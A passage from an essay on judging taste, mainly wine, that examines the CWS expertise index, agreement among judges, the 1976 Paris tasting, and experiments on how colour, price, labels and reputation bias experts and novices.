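One such test used mental arithmetic. Twenty students saw pairs of numbers for a few seconds and had 30 seconds to estimate the sum or product without paper. Each student did 64 problems at each of three levels of difficulty, for both addition and multiplication, then repeated them all in a new order. Students with a higher CWS tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.46. The correlation was 0.50 without one student whose CWS was far higher than anyone else's.

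In the other test, twelve experienced golfers each made two rounds of 21 putts toward a taped cross from nine starting points, between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. The experimenters based the index only on how far the ball rolled, without considering the correct distance or whether the ball went in the right direction. Even so, the index's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.68.

That result is impressive for a calculation that ignores the target, but it is less reassuring about taste, because every golfer was aiming at the same cross. Someone who steadily hit each ball 20 centimetres too far would have the same CWS as someone who hit each one the right distance, since adding a constant changes neither mean square. The index did well partly because few experienced golfers make large, steady errors. Such errors are a concern with wine, because judges may differ in what they are aiming at and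 nobody can measure how far they are from the target.

The golfers and students also knew nothing about the CWS index and were trying to be accurate. A wine judge who knew that a competition would select judges by CWS could raise her CWS by choosing one obvious feature, such as sweetness, and rating every wine by it.

The CWS index has also failed to separate groups that ought to differ. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a series of weather-related flying scenarios. CWS scores were unrelated to flight experience and did not differ significantly between the three groups.

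One explanation is that the index missed real expertise. Geography students may know enough about weather to sort the scenarios consistently without knowing which conditions are most dangerous in an aircraft. Another is that flight experience does not teach pilots much about judging weather from a written scenario, in which case the index was right and experience was a bad measure of expertise. The experienced judges who failed in Hodgson and Cao's study make the second explanation more plausible. But the pilot study does not show which is correct because, unlike the golf experiment, it compares the index with experience rather than a known answer.

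### Stable for the wrong reasons

Weiss and Shanteau present discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise but accept that they are not sufficient. Someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can have a very high CWS. According to Bodington, the State Fair judges' forms list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar. If the form gave the same figures for all three glasses of a wine, a judge could score by sugar content alone, without tasting the wine. She would separate the wines clearly and repeat her scores exactly, so her inconsistency would be zero and her CWS infinite.

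Fixed prejudices can also produce repeatable scores. If Paul learned to like sweetness because it came with calories and good company, he may give every sweetish red a high mark for the rest of his life. This conditioned preference responds to something he can taste, so it will persist however many times he is served the same wine blind.

Whether stability can distinguish Paul from Marta therefore depends on how Paul's preference arose. Suppose that 80 in 100 drinkers like Marta would pass a good blind test of stability. If Paul's liking depends on the label, hiding it removes most of the basis for his scores, and perhaps 10 in 100 drinkers like him would pass. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 8, which is strong evidence of cultivation. If his liking depends on a flavour, 80 in 100 drinkers like him might also pass, and the ratio would be 1, so a pass would not help distinguish him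 from Marta.

If he could see the labels, even the first kind of Paul would be perfectly consistent. A critic who publishes the same opinion of the same famous estate every autumn has shown only this kind of consistency.

Memory can also make scores stable. A judge who recognises a wine from earlier in the day can repeat the score without judging the wine again, and wine experts are better than novices at remembering wines. This is probably a small problem in a flight of 30 similar reds, but it is serious for works such as short stories, which a reader would recognise on a second reading the same afternoon. An experimenter could wait a year for the reader to forget the story, but by then the reader's taste may have changed.

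Over a longer period, a judge who is still learning ought to revise her opinions. In her first year, Marta may have given 93 points to a rich, heavily oaked wine that she would now give 86, because she has since noticed how little the wine has besides oak. Such changes would lower the correlation between her scores in the two years and make her look less reliable than Paul, who has learned nothing.

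Separating learning from noise requires repeat scores both within a day and across years. An unsteady judge will contradict herself within an afternoon, while a learner should be fairly consistent on any given day, even if her scores change a lot from year to year. Her discrimination should also improve as her scores change. In simulated air traffic control, trainees' CWS kept rising with practice after simpler measures, such as the number of accidents, had stopped improving. With wine, the experimenter would also need to allow for the bottles changing over six years.

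A lasting shift in Marta's scores could still come from new friends or a fashion for lighter wines. If she has learned something, she should be able to say what she now notices in the oaky wine and identify it blind in similar wines. If her scores have changed but she discriminates no better than before, the shift more likely came from a change of company.

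## Agreement among experts

Marta could also compare notes with other experienced tasters to check whether she has learned something. If they have marked down the same oaky wine, she has some reason to think the fault is in the wine. Hume relied on a similar idea when he made the joint verdict of true judges the standard of taste. But experienced wine judges agree only modestly, and much of their agreement could come from having learned from the same people.

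### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the average pairwise correlation. An experimenter correlates two judges' scores for the same wines, repeats this for every pair of judges, and averages the results. This measure does not show whether some judges are more generous than others. Suppose Marta gives four wines 82, 86, 90 and 94 points, and a colleague gives each wine four points more. Their scores correlate perfectly, although they never give a wine the same score.

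The intraclass correlation can count this difference as disagreement:

intraclass correlation = variance between wines / (variance between wines + variance between judges + leftover variance)

For Marta and her colleague, the variance is about 26.7 between wines and 8 between judges, with no residual variance, so the intraclass correlation is 0.77. Another version of the correlation leaves out the variance between judges and would be 1 for these two. That version is good enough for a competition that only ranks the wines. If the competition gives Gold to every wine with at least 90 points, the variance between judges matters, because Marta would award two Golds and her colleague three.

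Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, such as Gold or no Gold. It corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges can agree about most wines largely by chance. If each gives Gold to 10 wines out of 100 and they have four Golds in common, they agree about 88 of the wines. They would agree about 82 on average if they handed out their Golds at random, so their kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33.

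Averaging over many people can make agreement look much stronger than it is. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.98, but the typical correlation between two individuals in the same data was only about 0.40. The correlation of 0.79 reported earlier, between two groups' liking for brands, was also based on averages.

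### How closely wine judges agree

In the studies Ashton reviewed, experienced wine judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.34 on average. Agreement was substantially higher in the six other fields he compared, which included medicine, auditing and weather forecasting. Some wine panels agree more than this average. Bodington reported that most correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 California State Fair fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

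How consistently judges repeat their own scores limits how closely they can agree with each other. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* shows how much the gap between self-consistency and agreement can vary. When people judged the gender of unfamiliar faces, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, so they shared nearly all of their stable opinions. For dominance the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, which leaves much more room for private taste, a steady preference that other people do not share.

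Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women, none of them art experts, rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later to separate private taste from noise. Leaving aside differences in how generously the women rated overall, private taste accounted for 74 per cent of the stable variation in ratings of the paintings, but only 36 per cent for the faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports a private share of 59 to 75 per cent for voices, depending on the style of singing or speech.

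A similar calculation for wine is rough because the averages come from different sets of studies. Ashton found an average self-consistency of 0.50. If 0.34 of the variation in scores is shared, about 0.16 is private taste and the remaining 0.50 is noise. Private taste would then make up about a third of the judges' stable opinions, close to the figure for faces. On these numbers, wine judges disagree more because their scores are unsteady than because their tastes differ.

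Some of the disagreement may come from judges scoring different things. In *Wine Stars & Bars*, Bodington (2025) describes judges comparing notes after a tasting and finding that one rated how typical a wine was of its kind, another its quality, and a third whether they liked it. Several had guessed the price and adjusted their ratings accordingly. Agreement also depends on the choice of wines, since, as Bodington points out, even poor judges would agree with good ones about a glass of vinegar.

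Competitions agree with each other even less than judges do. Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, followed more than 4,000 wines and found a mean correlation of 0.11 between competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 per cent won at least one Gold, but 84 per cent of those Gold winners received no award in at least one other competition. Hodgson concluded that winning Gold at one competition made a wine no more likely to win Gold at another. Luck alone could produce many Gold winners. If five competitions each gave Gold to a random 12 per cent of entries, a wine entered in all five would have a 47 per cent chance of winning at least one. The organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair's competition dismissed the findings as "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for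 critics to swallow*.

The figure of 0.11 is surprisingly low. If individual judges correlate at 0.34, the average scores of two separate panels of four should correlate at about 0.67, because averaging removes much of the noise and personal taste. Medals are cruder than scores, and different competitions open different bottles, which would lower the correlation somewhat. But the judges at one competition taste the wines under the same conditions, sometimes in the same order and with the same information on their forms. Some of the agreement within a competition may therefore come from these shared conditions and would disappear at another competition.

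When the food scientist Harry Lawless and his colleagues compared experts with consumers, the expert panels' scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.33 to 0.46 with consumers' scores. These are correlations between panels, so individual experts may have agreed much less. If each panel had ten members, for example, a correlation of 0.7 between panels would require a correlation of only about 0.19 between individuals.

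The experts evidently shared something that the consumers lacked. The correlations would be the same whether the experts noticed things in the wine that the consumers missed or had learned which wines experts are supposed to like.

### From agreement to expertise

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement is a necessary condition of expertise. If a question has one correct answer and several people are good at finding it, they will usually give the same answer. When two doctors examine the same slide and only one diagnoses cancer, at least one of them is wrong.

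Low agreement therefore limits how good a group of judges can be. Suppose nine judges correlate with each other at 0.34 on average. Call the average of their correlations with some standard *a*. The standard could be the wine's true quality or anything else. The judges' combined score cannot correlate with that standard at more than 1, which implies that:

*a*² ≤ (1 + 8 × 0.34) / 9

The maximum value of *a* is about 0.64. One or two of the judges could still be excellent, but the group as a whole cannot be. High agreement does not show that the judges are good, because nine judges could agree perfectly and still have zero correlation with quality.

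Even so, agreement often goes with accuracy. In 1985 Alison Hubbard Ashton (not the Ashton who reviewed the wine studies) found that agreement correlated with accuracy in accounting judgments that had correct answers. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) reported in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* that people whose decisions are more similar to other people's also tend to be more accurate. This held for diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, geopolitical forecasts and answers to general-knowledge questions. The researchers needed the correct answers only to check that similarity predicted accuracy, so someone could use similarity to pick out good doctors before any biopsy results came back.

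The method works because people who judge independently and are usually right tend to agree with each other. Suppose a group of doctors is right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. A doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with a typical member of the group on 66 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). One who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree on 54 per cent.

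If the group is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because a textbook has misled them, the better doctor will agree with a colleague on 42 per cent of cases and the worse one on 48 per cent. The method would therefore select the worse doctor. In medicine, somebody would eventually notice that the group was doing worse than chance, but nobody can check this with wine.

In the extreme case, judging tasters by agreement counts against a lone dissenter who is right. A taster who insisted in 1970 that Californian Cabernet could compete with Bordeaux would have looked like a bad judge. Sancho's kinsmen would have looked equally bad until someone found the key.

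Weiss and Shanteau deliberately left agreement out of their index of expertise. They point out that experts learn from their disagreements, so experts who all agreed would have trouble finding their field's mistakes. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, likewise name consistency and discrimination, but not agreement with other judges, as the "silver standards" when there is no correct answer to check against.

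Some disagreement can make a consensus more convincing. In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén argues that if scientists disagree openly about some theories, the public has more reason to trust them about the theories they agree on. In a later paper, Dellsén extends the argument to disagreement about the consensus theory itself. Unanimity may result from social pressure, and a few dissenters are a sign that people feel free to object. By the same reasoning, critics who disagree about most wines are more believable when they all praise one.

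### Shared schooling

At a symposium described in UC Davis' *Vine to Mind 2026* (2026), the finance professor Philippe Masset divided a wine score into four parts: the quality of the wine, differences in how individuals perceive and score it, the conditions of the tasting, and noise. His list does not separate out preferences that judges have learned as a group, which matter a great deal when agreement is the evidence.

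A simple model can include it. Let each rating be the sum of four independent parts:

rating = quality + shared schooling + private taste + noise

Quality here means whatever in the wine affects well-trained judges, wherever they trained. Shared schooling is a preference, unrelated to quality, that judges have absorbed from the same teachers, books or colleagues. Private taste is one judge's own preference, which stays the same from one tasting to the next. Noise is the variation in a judge's responses that changes with every tasting.

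Two judges share only the first two parts, so the correlation between their ratings is the variance of those two parts divided by the total variance. Suppose a group of tasters with no shared schooling goes to a wine school, which might teach them to like what the teacher likes or to perceive more. The table gives a set of variances for each case and shows what follows from them.

| | Before the school | Taught to conform | Taught to perceive |
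|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Variance from shared schooling | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance from private taste | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A judge's correlation with their own repeat scores | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A judge's correlation with quality | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of a nine-judge average with quality | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

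The conforming school doubles the agreement between its students without making any of them a better judge of quality, and it makes their panel worse. The average of nine untrained tasters correlates with quality at 0.87, because their private tastes largely cancel out. Nine conforming graduates share a preference that averaging cannot remove, so their average correlates with quality at only 0.67. Competition organisers would probably still prefer the graduates because they agree more.

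The other school produces the same agreement by teaching its students to perceive more. Stability is 0.75 in every column, so it does not distinguish the schools either. Someone who saw only the graduates' scores could not tell whether the school had given them a cultivated taste or a conditioned preference.

Comparing graduates with judges who learned elsewhere reveals the difference. Suppose a second school, with different teachers and no contact with the first, has trained students in the same way. If both schools teach perception, the judgments of graduates from different schools will correlate at 0.50, just as those of two classmates do. If each school instead teaches students to conform to its own preferences, and the two sets of preferences are unrelated, the correlation between schools will be only 0.25. Agreement is therefore evidence of cultivation only when the judges have separate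 histories.

Paul's agreement with his friends is very weak evidence by this test, since they drank the same wine at the same dinners. Marta's agreement with her tasting group is not much stronger, because she argued with the same few people for six years and one confident member could have persuaded the others. It would be better evidence if her scores for a set of unlabelled Burgundies matched those of a taster in another country who had learned from different people.

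Tasters with separate histories may still agree for reasons other than training. People everywhere tend to like sweetness, so two people in different countries might prefer the same sweet wine without having learned anything. An experimenter could check for this by giving the same wines to untrained people in both countries. If the untrained people agreed across countries as closely as the trained tasters did, the tasters' agreement would not be evidence that training had taught them to perceive more.

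Experts with separate histories are also hard to find. For the 2026 tasting that accompanied the symposium, UC Davis deliberately chose 16 judges from varied backgrounds, including critics, sommeliers, educators and winemakers, who tasted 25 wines in random order. But people in different jobs may have learned from the same books, possibly including *The Wine Bible*, which one of the judges wrote. The ticketed guests, who rated the wines independently, also put the judges' favourite red first. That is somewhat more persuasive than agreement within the panel, although the guests had probably read some of the same critics.

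### The Paris tasting of 1976

The best-known failure of expert agreement about wine came at a tasting on May 24, 1976. Steven Spurrier, a British wine merchant in Paris, and his colleague Patricia Gallagher invited nine French experts to taste French and Californian wines without knowing which was which. The judges included restaurateurs, a sommelier, the editor of a wine magazine and a co-owner of the Domaine de la Romanée-Conti. They tasted ten reds and ten whites and scored each wine out of 20. Stag's Leap Wine Cellars' 1973 Cabernet Sauvignon came first among the reds and Chateau Montelena first among the whites, both of them Californian.

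According to UC Davis, the judges had been convinced that California could not compete with Bordeaux or Burgundy. Most experts then agreed. Alexander, in *Is Wine Fake?*, suggests several reasons for the mistake. The wine trade was largely French and may have been patriotic. Nobody wanted to be the only one to take California seriously. Since nobody expected much of the wines, few experts studied them closely enough to find out they were good. In the model's terms, this belief was shared schooling that depended on the label, so it could not directly affect the scores once Spurrier had hidden the labels.

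Without the labels, the judges agreed only weakly about the wines, with estimates of agreement ranging from 0.16 to 0.44. The higher figure is the average over all 55 pairs of tasters for the white wines, based on correlations Bodington prints. Leaving out Spurrier and Gallagher, whose scores did not count, would raise it to 0.54. The experts had been nearly unanimous about a general claim that turned out to be wrong, but they disagreed considerably about individual wines.

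Even the agreement about particular glasses is suspect. Raymond Oliver and Jean-Claude Vrinat, who represented two famous Paris restaurants, gave the white wines scores that correlated at 1.00. The scores of Odette Kahn, a magazine editor, correlated with theirs at 0.93 and 0.94. A wine judge's repeated scores for the same wines usually correlate at only about 0.5, so two people tasting independently would hardly ever match so closely. George Taber, the only journalist present, reported that the judges discussed the wines as they scored them. If they did, discussion may have produced the closest agreement, which would make it less informative than the weaker agreement among the other judges.

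Some Californian bottles did well at the Judgment of Paris tasting, which was enough to refute the belief that Californian wine could not compete. The tasting is much weaker evidence that the winner, Stag's Leap, was the best wine. French reds came second, third and fourth. Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero (2022), in *Tracking the wines of the Judgment of Paris over time*, calculate that Stag's Leap would have tied with Château Mouton-Rothschild if one judge had given it 15 instead of 16.5. Château Haut-Brion would have won under another common way of combining votes.

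Gergaud and colleagues then collected critics' ratings of the same ten red wines in later vintages. After they adjusted for each region's average in each year, Haut-Brion, Léoville Las Cases and Mouton-Rothschild ranked highest and Stag's Leap ranked eighth. They conclude that either the judges had overrated the 1973 Stag's Leap or it was an unusually good year for the winery. But this kind of agreement among critics did not hold up in the 1976 blind tasting. Critics read each other, and some taste famous wines with the label in view, so their high opinion of the Bordeaux châteaux could be partly due to prestige.

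Blind tastings of the original bottles are better evidence about those particular wines. In 2006, two panels of nine judges, one in London and one in the Napa Valley, tasted the same reds, and *California triumphs again at Judgment of Paris re-run* reports that the Californian wines won easily. The wine critic James Suckling and Marie Suckling repeated the tasting in San Francisco in May 2026. *Judgment of Paris Revisited* (2026) reports that Californian wines took the first two places, but the winner, Heitz Cellar's Martha's Vineyard 1970, had finished in the bottom half in 1976.

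The wines had aged for decades before the later tasters tried them, so a different ranking does not mean that the first judges were wrong. The later tasters were also not entirely independent of the first panel, because they would have known the 1976 results. A taster who expects the Californian wines to win may score any wine that seems Californian more generously.

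## Resistance to colour, price and labels

Steven Spurrier hid the labels at his 1976 tasting, but an experimenter can learn more by changing them. If judges give the same wine a higher average score when it is poured from a grander bottle, the label must have caused the difference, whatever score the wine deserves. Such tests measure part of what Hume called freedom from prejudice. Psychologists have run them with dyes, prices, sponsors' logos and the names of museums, and training has not protected people consistently. Art experts ignored a logo that swayed other people, but food colouring seems to mislead experienced wine tasters more easily than beginners.

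### A white wine dyed red

The most famous of these experiments, described in *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001), is widely misreported. Its 54 tasters were undergraduates in the oenology faculty at Bordeaux, and nobody asked them whether a wine was red or white. In the popular version, which Alexander quotes from *The Guardian*, 54 wine experts described a red wine and a white without noticing that both came from the same bottle and that one contained red dye.

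In about 15,000 tasting notes from four professional sources, Morrot and colleagues found that writers mostly described red wines by naming red or dark things, such as cherries and blackcurrants, and white wines by naming pale or yellow ones, such as honey and lemon. To test whether colour was guiding the choice of words, the researchers gave students a white Bordeaux and a red. Each student listed words for the smells and said which wine had more of each smell. A week later the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order, along with two glasses of the same white wine, one of them dyed red. They gave the dyed wine most of the words they had used for the real red, and few of those they had used for the white.

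The students had to assign every word to one glass or the other, even if they thought it suited both equally. Since both glasses held the same wine, colour was almost the only basis a student had for placing a word like "raspberry". Alexander suggests that some students may have thought neither wine smelled much like a red, but still had to assign the red-wine words to one of them. The results could therefore be very lopsided even if colour influenced the students only slightly.

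The dye may also have had a faint taste. In a separate check, 50 people did six triangle tests each with the dyed and undyed wine in opaque glasses. They were right 120 times out of 300, when guessing would average 100. Morrot and colleagues counted this as no significant difference, but across all 300 tests, guessing would produce a score that high only about one time in a hundred. The score of 40 per cent is what people would get if they noticed a difference one time in ten and guessed the rest. A difference that faint could hardly make a white wine smell of raspberries, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

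Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red*, replaced the forced choice with ratings. Tasters rated the strength of various odours in a white wine, the same wine dyed red, and a real red. They still rated the red-wine odours stronger in the dyed wine than in the undyed one. When the wines were served in black glasses, tasters smelled some of those odours in the white wine too, though less strongly than in the red. Twistel and colleagues suggest that a red colour directs attention to odours that are already there. If so, the Bordeaux students who reported raspberry may have been smelling selectively, which is a lesser failing than imagining an odour that was absent.

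Nguyen and Durner (2024), in *SENSORY EVALUATION OF WINE AROMA*, found a similar shift among experts without dyeing the wine. Their panel rated 48 red and white wines, first in black glasses and then in clear ones. Once the experts could see the wines, ratings for citrus and stone fruit generally rose for the whites and fell for the reds, while ratings for red fruit, dark fruit and oak generally fell for the whites and rose for the reds. The clear glasses always came second, but tasting the wines twice would not by itself move the ratings of reds and whites in opposite directions. Even with the black glasses, the experts seem to have been guessing the colour. They gave three oaked Chardonnays high ratings for red and dark fruit, apparently because they took the oak as a sign of red wine.

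### When an expert should trust the colour

The largest experiment with dyed wine had 168 participants, 79 of whom worked in the wine trade or had at least five years' experience of formal tasting. According to Spence, he and Wang gave them a white wine, a rosé, and the same white wine dyed to look exactly like the rosé. The experienced tasters judged the dyed wine to be much more like the rosé than like the undyed white, and colour appeared to influence them more than it influenced the others. Spence notes that Parr, White and Heatherbell had reported the same pattern in 2003.

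The tasters did notice something was wrong. They liked the fake rosé less than either real wine and found it harder to describe than the real rosé.

Spence argues that experts are more susceptible because colour means more to them. Beginners may only distinguish red, white and rosé, while experts learn to examine the colour before they taste because it is often informative. White wines darken with age while reds grow paler, a bluish tint suggests a young red, and warm regions and thick-skinned grapes tend to give deeper colours. Knowing this gives experts much more specific expectations about a wine before tasting it.

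Colour also predicts smell to some extent. In *The odor of colors*, Ballester, Abdi and Langlois (2009) asked experts and novices to sort 18 wines, served in dark glasses, by smell alone. Both groups could identify the reds and the whites, but not the rosés, and the experts did no better than the novices. Morrot and colleagues found that people could tell whether an unseen wine was red or white about 70 per cent of the time. This is much better than the popular story implies, but far less reliable than looking at the wine.

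An expert might therefore be right to trust the colour over her nose. Suppose that one red-looking wine in a thousand is really a dyed white, and that Marta can identify a wine's colour by smell 70 per cent of the time. If a red-looking glass smells to her like a white, the odds that it is a red are:

999 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 428 to 1

Even if she judged correctly by smell 99 per cent of the time, the odds would still be about ten to one in favour of red. Concluding that the wine is red would be a mistake in the laboratory but sensible almost everywhere else.

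This defends Marta's guess about what kind of wine she has, but not a description of its aroma that comes mainly from its colour. When a competition asks her how much raspberry she can smell, her answer is supposed to come from her nose. If it comes mainly from the colour, anyone could have given it by looking at the glass. Nguyen and Durner conclude that descriptions driven by colour do not help tasters assess aroma objectively, and the defence gives no reason to disagree.

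If experience makes people easier to fool with dye, the dye test is a poor marker of cultivated taste. Suppose that 30 in 100 experienced drinkers like Marta would describe the dyed wine as a white, compared with 50 in 100 like Paul, who has never studied what the colours mean. The likelihood ratio for resisting the dye would be 0.6, so passing the test would lower the probability that someone's taste is cultivated from 50 per cent to about 38. The actual numbers might be quite different, but passing would still be evidence against cultivated taste as long as experienced drinkers resisted the dye less often than novices.

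### What a price is worth

A taster should trust a wine's price only to the extent that price predicts enjoyment when nobody knows it. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 tasters, about 12 per cent of whom had some wine training, tried 523 wines costing between $1.65 and $150. They rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, and neither they nor the servers knew anything about it except its colour.

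Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Goldstein's model predicts that untrained tasters would rate a wine about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale than one a tenth of the price, while trained tasters would rate it about 7 points higher. The difference between the groups is fairly well established, but the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine is less certain, since chance alone would produce an effect that large nearly one time in ten. Price and training together explained only about 0.5 per cent of the variation in ratings.

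The pattern was stronger when Goldstein and colleagues left out the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the wines, leaving prices from $6 to $15. By the same kind of calculation, untrained tasters would rate a $15 wine about 6 points lower than a $6 one, and trained tasters would rate it about 7 points higher.

As in other comparisons of trained and untrained tasters, the gap could come from who signs up for courses or what students learn to approve of, as well as from what they learn to perceive. Price also depends partly on expert opinion. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that good ratings from the critic Robert Parker raised the price of Bordeaux, so trained tasters who prefer expensive wines may partly be agreeing with Parker.

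Goldstein and colleagues describe two experiments by Roman Weil in which people did triangle tests with pairs of wines whose prices differed about tenfold. They picked the odd one out 40 or 41 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Those who succeeded were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the more expensive one.

Goldstein's figures give a rough limit on how far a price should move a reasonable taster's score. If Marta learns that a bottle costs $200 instead of $20, she might expect to like it about 7 points more, but the price should affect her score by less than that once she has tasted it. If her score rises by 15 points, she is giving the price too much weight. A high price gives an untrained drinker no reason to expect more pleasure.

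Yet a false price can change how much people enjoy a wine. Goldstein and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment by Plassmann's team in which people found the same wine more pleasant when they thought it cost more, and brain activity associated with pleasantness rose too. An experiment with beer suggests that such information affects the tasting itself. Lee's team added vinegar to a beer and told some people before they drank it and others after they drank it but before they rated it. Those told beforehand rated the beer lower than those told afterwards. If knowing about the vinegar had changed only what people were willing to say, the timing should not have mattered. A drinker who loves a wine because it is expensive may therefore be reporting a real pleasure.

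Studies have produced conflicting results on whether overstating or understating a wine's price has more effect. In *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, 140 people tasted three wines. Overstating the price of the cheap wine made it more pleasant, but understating the price of the expensive one had no effect. But Masset and Raub (2022), in *Make wine shine*, cite a 2019 experiment by Goldstein in which presenting a wine as cheap hurt it more than presenting it as expensive helped.

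Experience does not fully protect drinkers from the influence of price and labels. In *The impact of setting on wine tasting experiments*, Lewis, Charters and colleagues (2019) served knowledgeable drinkers in Dijon five supposedly different wines, though two wines appeared twice under different labels. Fifty-eight drinkers took part at a formal tasting in 2014 and 52 at a restaurant lunch in 2016. Both times, the appellation or brand, the label and the price largely determined their ratings and how much they would pay, and none of them noticed the deception.

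The prices people offered are weak evidence of prejudice, because a famous label makes a bottle worth more to someone who wants to resell it or impress a guest. The ratings are harder to explain this way, but the drinkers at the lunch had good reason to believe the people pouring, who were their own professors. Lewis and colleagues also had no untrained group for comparison, so their experiments do not show whether training had reduced or increased the effect of the labels.

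### Logos, museums and a stall in Central Park

A sponsor's logo is a better example of an irrelevant cue, since it gives no information about the painting next to it. Kirk and Freedberg (2015), in *Contextual bias and insulation against bias during aesthetic rating*, describe experiments in which Harvey's team told 151 people that one of two companies was sponsoring their participation, for $30, $100 or $300. The participants looked at 60 paintings, each shown beside the sponsor's logo or the other company's. When they rated the paintings afterwards, they preferred those that had appeared beside their sponsor's logo. This looks a lot like evaluative conditioning, with the money as the pleasant stimulus.

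Kirk, Harvey and Montague (2011), in *Domain expertise insulates against judgment bias by monetary favors*, repeated the experiment with art experts, who had formal training in a visual art and at least five years' work in the field. The paintings were by students, so that the experts would not recognise them. There were 20 experts and 20 non-experts, according to Scientific American's *Expertise Provides Protection against Bias*. The non-experts preferred the sponsored paintings, but the experts did not.

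With only 20 experts, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing a moderate effect, such as sponsorship shifting their ratings by half a standard deviation. The effects could also have averaged to zero because some experts favoured the sponsor's paintings while others marked them down out of suspicion.

If the experts did resist the logo, they may have done so through self-control rather than by seeing more in the paintings. While looking at the art, they had more activity than the non-experts in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control. Among non-experts, those who resisted the sponsor also showed a stronger change in the connection between this region and one that tracks how much people value things. We can't tell from brain activity alone what anyone was thinking, but these results are consistent with the experts suppressing a bias. Someone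 who has worked around galleries and donors for years has probably practised doing that, and could do it without being more perceptive about art.

Art experts have done much worse when the cue was a famous museum. One of the researchers told PsyPost about an experiment that mixed real works from the Museum of Modern Art in New York with fakes, which were expressionless photographs of women's faces. The experts were as bad as laypeople at identifying the fakes. They also rated the same fake higher if they believed it belonged to the museum, whereas this belief did not affect laypeople's ratings.

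As with the dyed wine, the experts could say that the cue is usually informative, since the museum's curators choose carefully. But colour is informative because dark-skinned grapes affect both the colour and the flavour of wine, whether or not anyone judges it. A museum's name is a guide to quality only if the curators assessed the works themselves instead of also relying on other people's opinions. If every expert defers to prestige, a reputation can survive without anyone seeing the quality it is supposed to reflect. PsyPost's interviewee suggests this may be why baffling art persists.

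Li (2024), in *Looking Expensive*, also found experts more susceptible than novices, in this case to a painting's setting. She digitally placed 16 paintings in a museum or on a street and asked 298 people how much they would pay for each at auction. She used a questionnaire on art knowledge to group them as novices, intermediates or experts. Li had expected the experts to ignore the setting, but it affected what they said they would pay more than it did for the other groups, even though they said they were familiar with the established paintings.

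These experts have a better excuse, because Li asked about money. A painting on a street corner that looks like a famous artist's work is almost certainly a copy. In October 2013 the street artist Banksy had a man sell his original canvases for $60 each from a stall in Central Park. Only eight sold that day, and two of them later fetched more than a thousand times as much at auction. Li describes an NBC editor with a background in art history who had been following Banksy's work in the city that month. She saw the stall but took the pictures for good imitations and didn't buy any. She was wrong, but the same inference would have been right at nearly every other stall in New York. Li notes that when van Paasschen's team asked people about beauty and liking instead of price, setting did not affect experts and novices differently.

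### The pianist's reputation and the sight of the player

Music gives people more time to correct a false first impression, but they don't always do so. In *Overcoming Bias*, Aydogan, Flaig and colleagues (2018) played eight pairs of 70-second piano recordings to 20 people without musical training. In each pair, two pianists played the same passage, and the researchers told the listeners that one was a world-renowned professional and the other a conservatory student. The listeners later heard each pair again with the labels swapped, so any average difference in how they responded to the "professional" and the "student" had to come from the labels.

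Listeners gave the "professional" performances an average rating of 4.74 out of 7 and the "student" ones 4.48, which agrees with an earlier experiment by Kroger and Margulis. Whether the player was really a professional had no detectable effect on the ratings. When listeners preferred a performance, the part of the brain that processes sound had been more active if it was labelled "professional", and this difference did not shrink over the 70 seconds. Aydogan and colleagues think people listened more attentively to the supposed professional, much as the tasters in Twistel's experiment may have attended to different smells because of the colour. If so, more listening would do little to correct the mistake, because the label affects how people listen.

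Rejecting the supposed professional was associated with more activity in the same control region that was more active in Kirk's art experts. Since none of these listeners had a trained ear, this is further reason to think that self-control can produce resistance. The experiment can't show whether musicians would have resisted better.

A more startling claim, from Chia-Jung Tsay's experiments on watching musicians, has not held up well. According to *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* (Wilbiks and Yi, 2022), Tsay reported that people could pick the winners of music competitions from silent video clips, but not from sound recordings. In one of her studies, musical novices watched six-second clips of three ensembles and chose the winner 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

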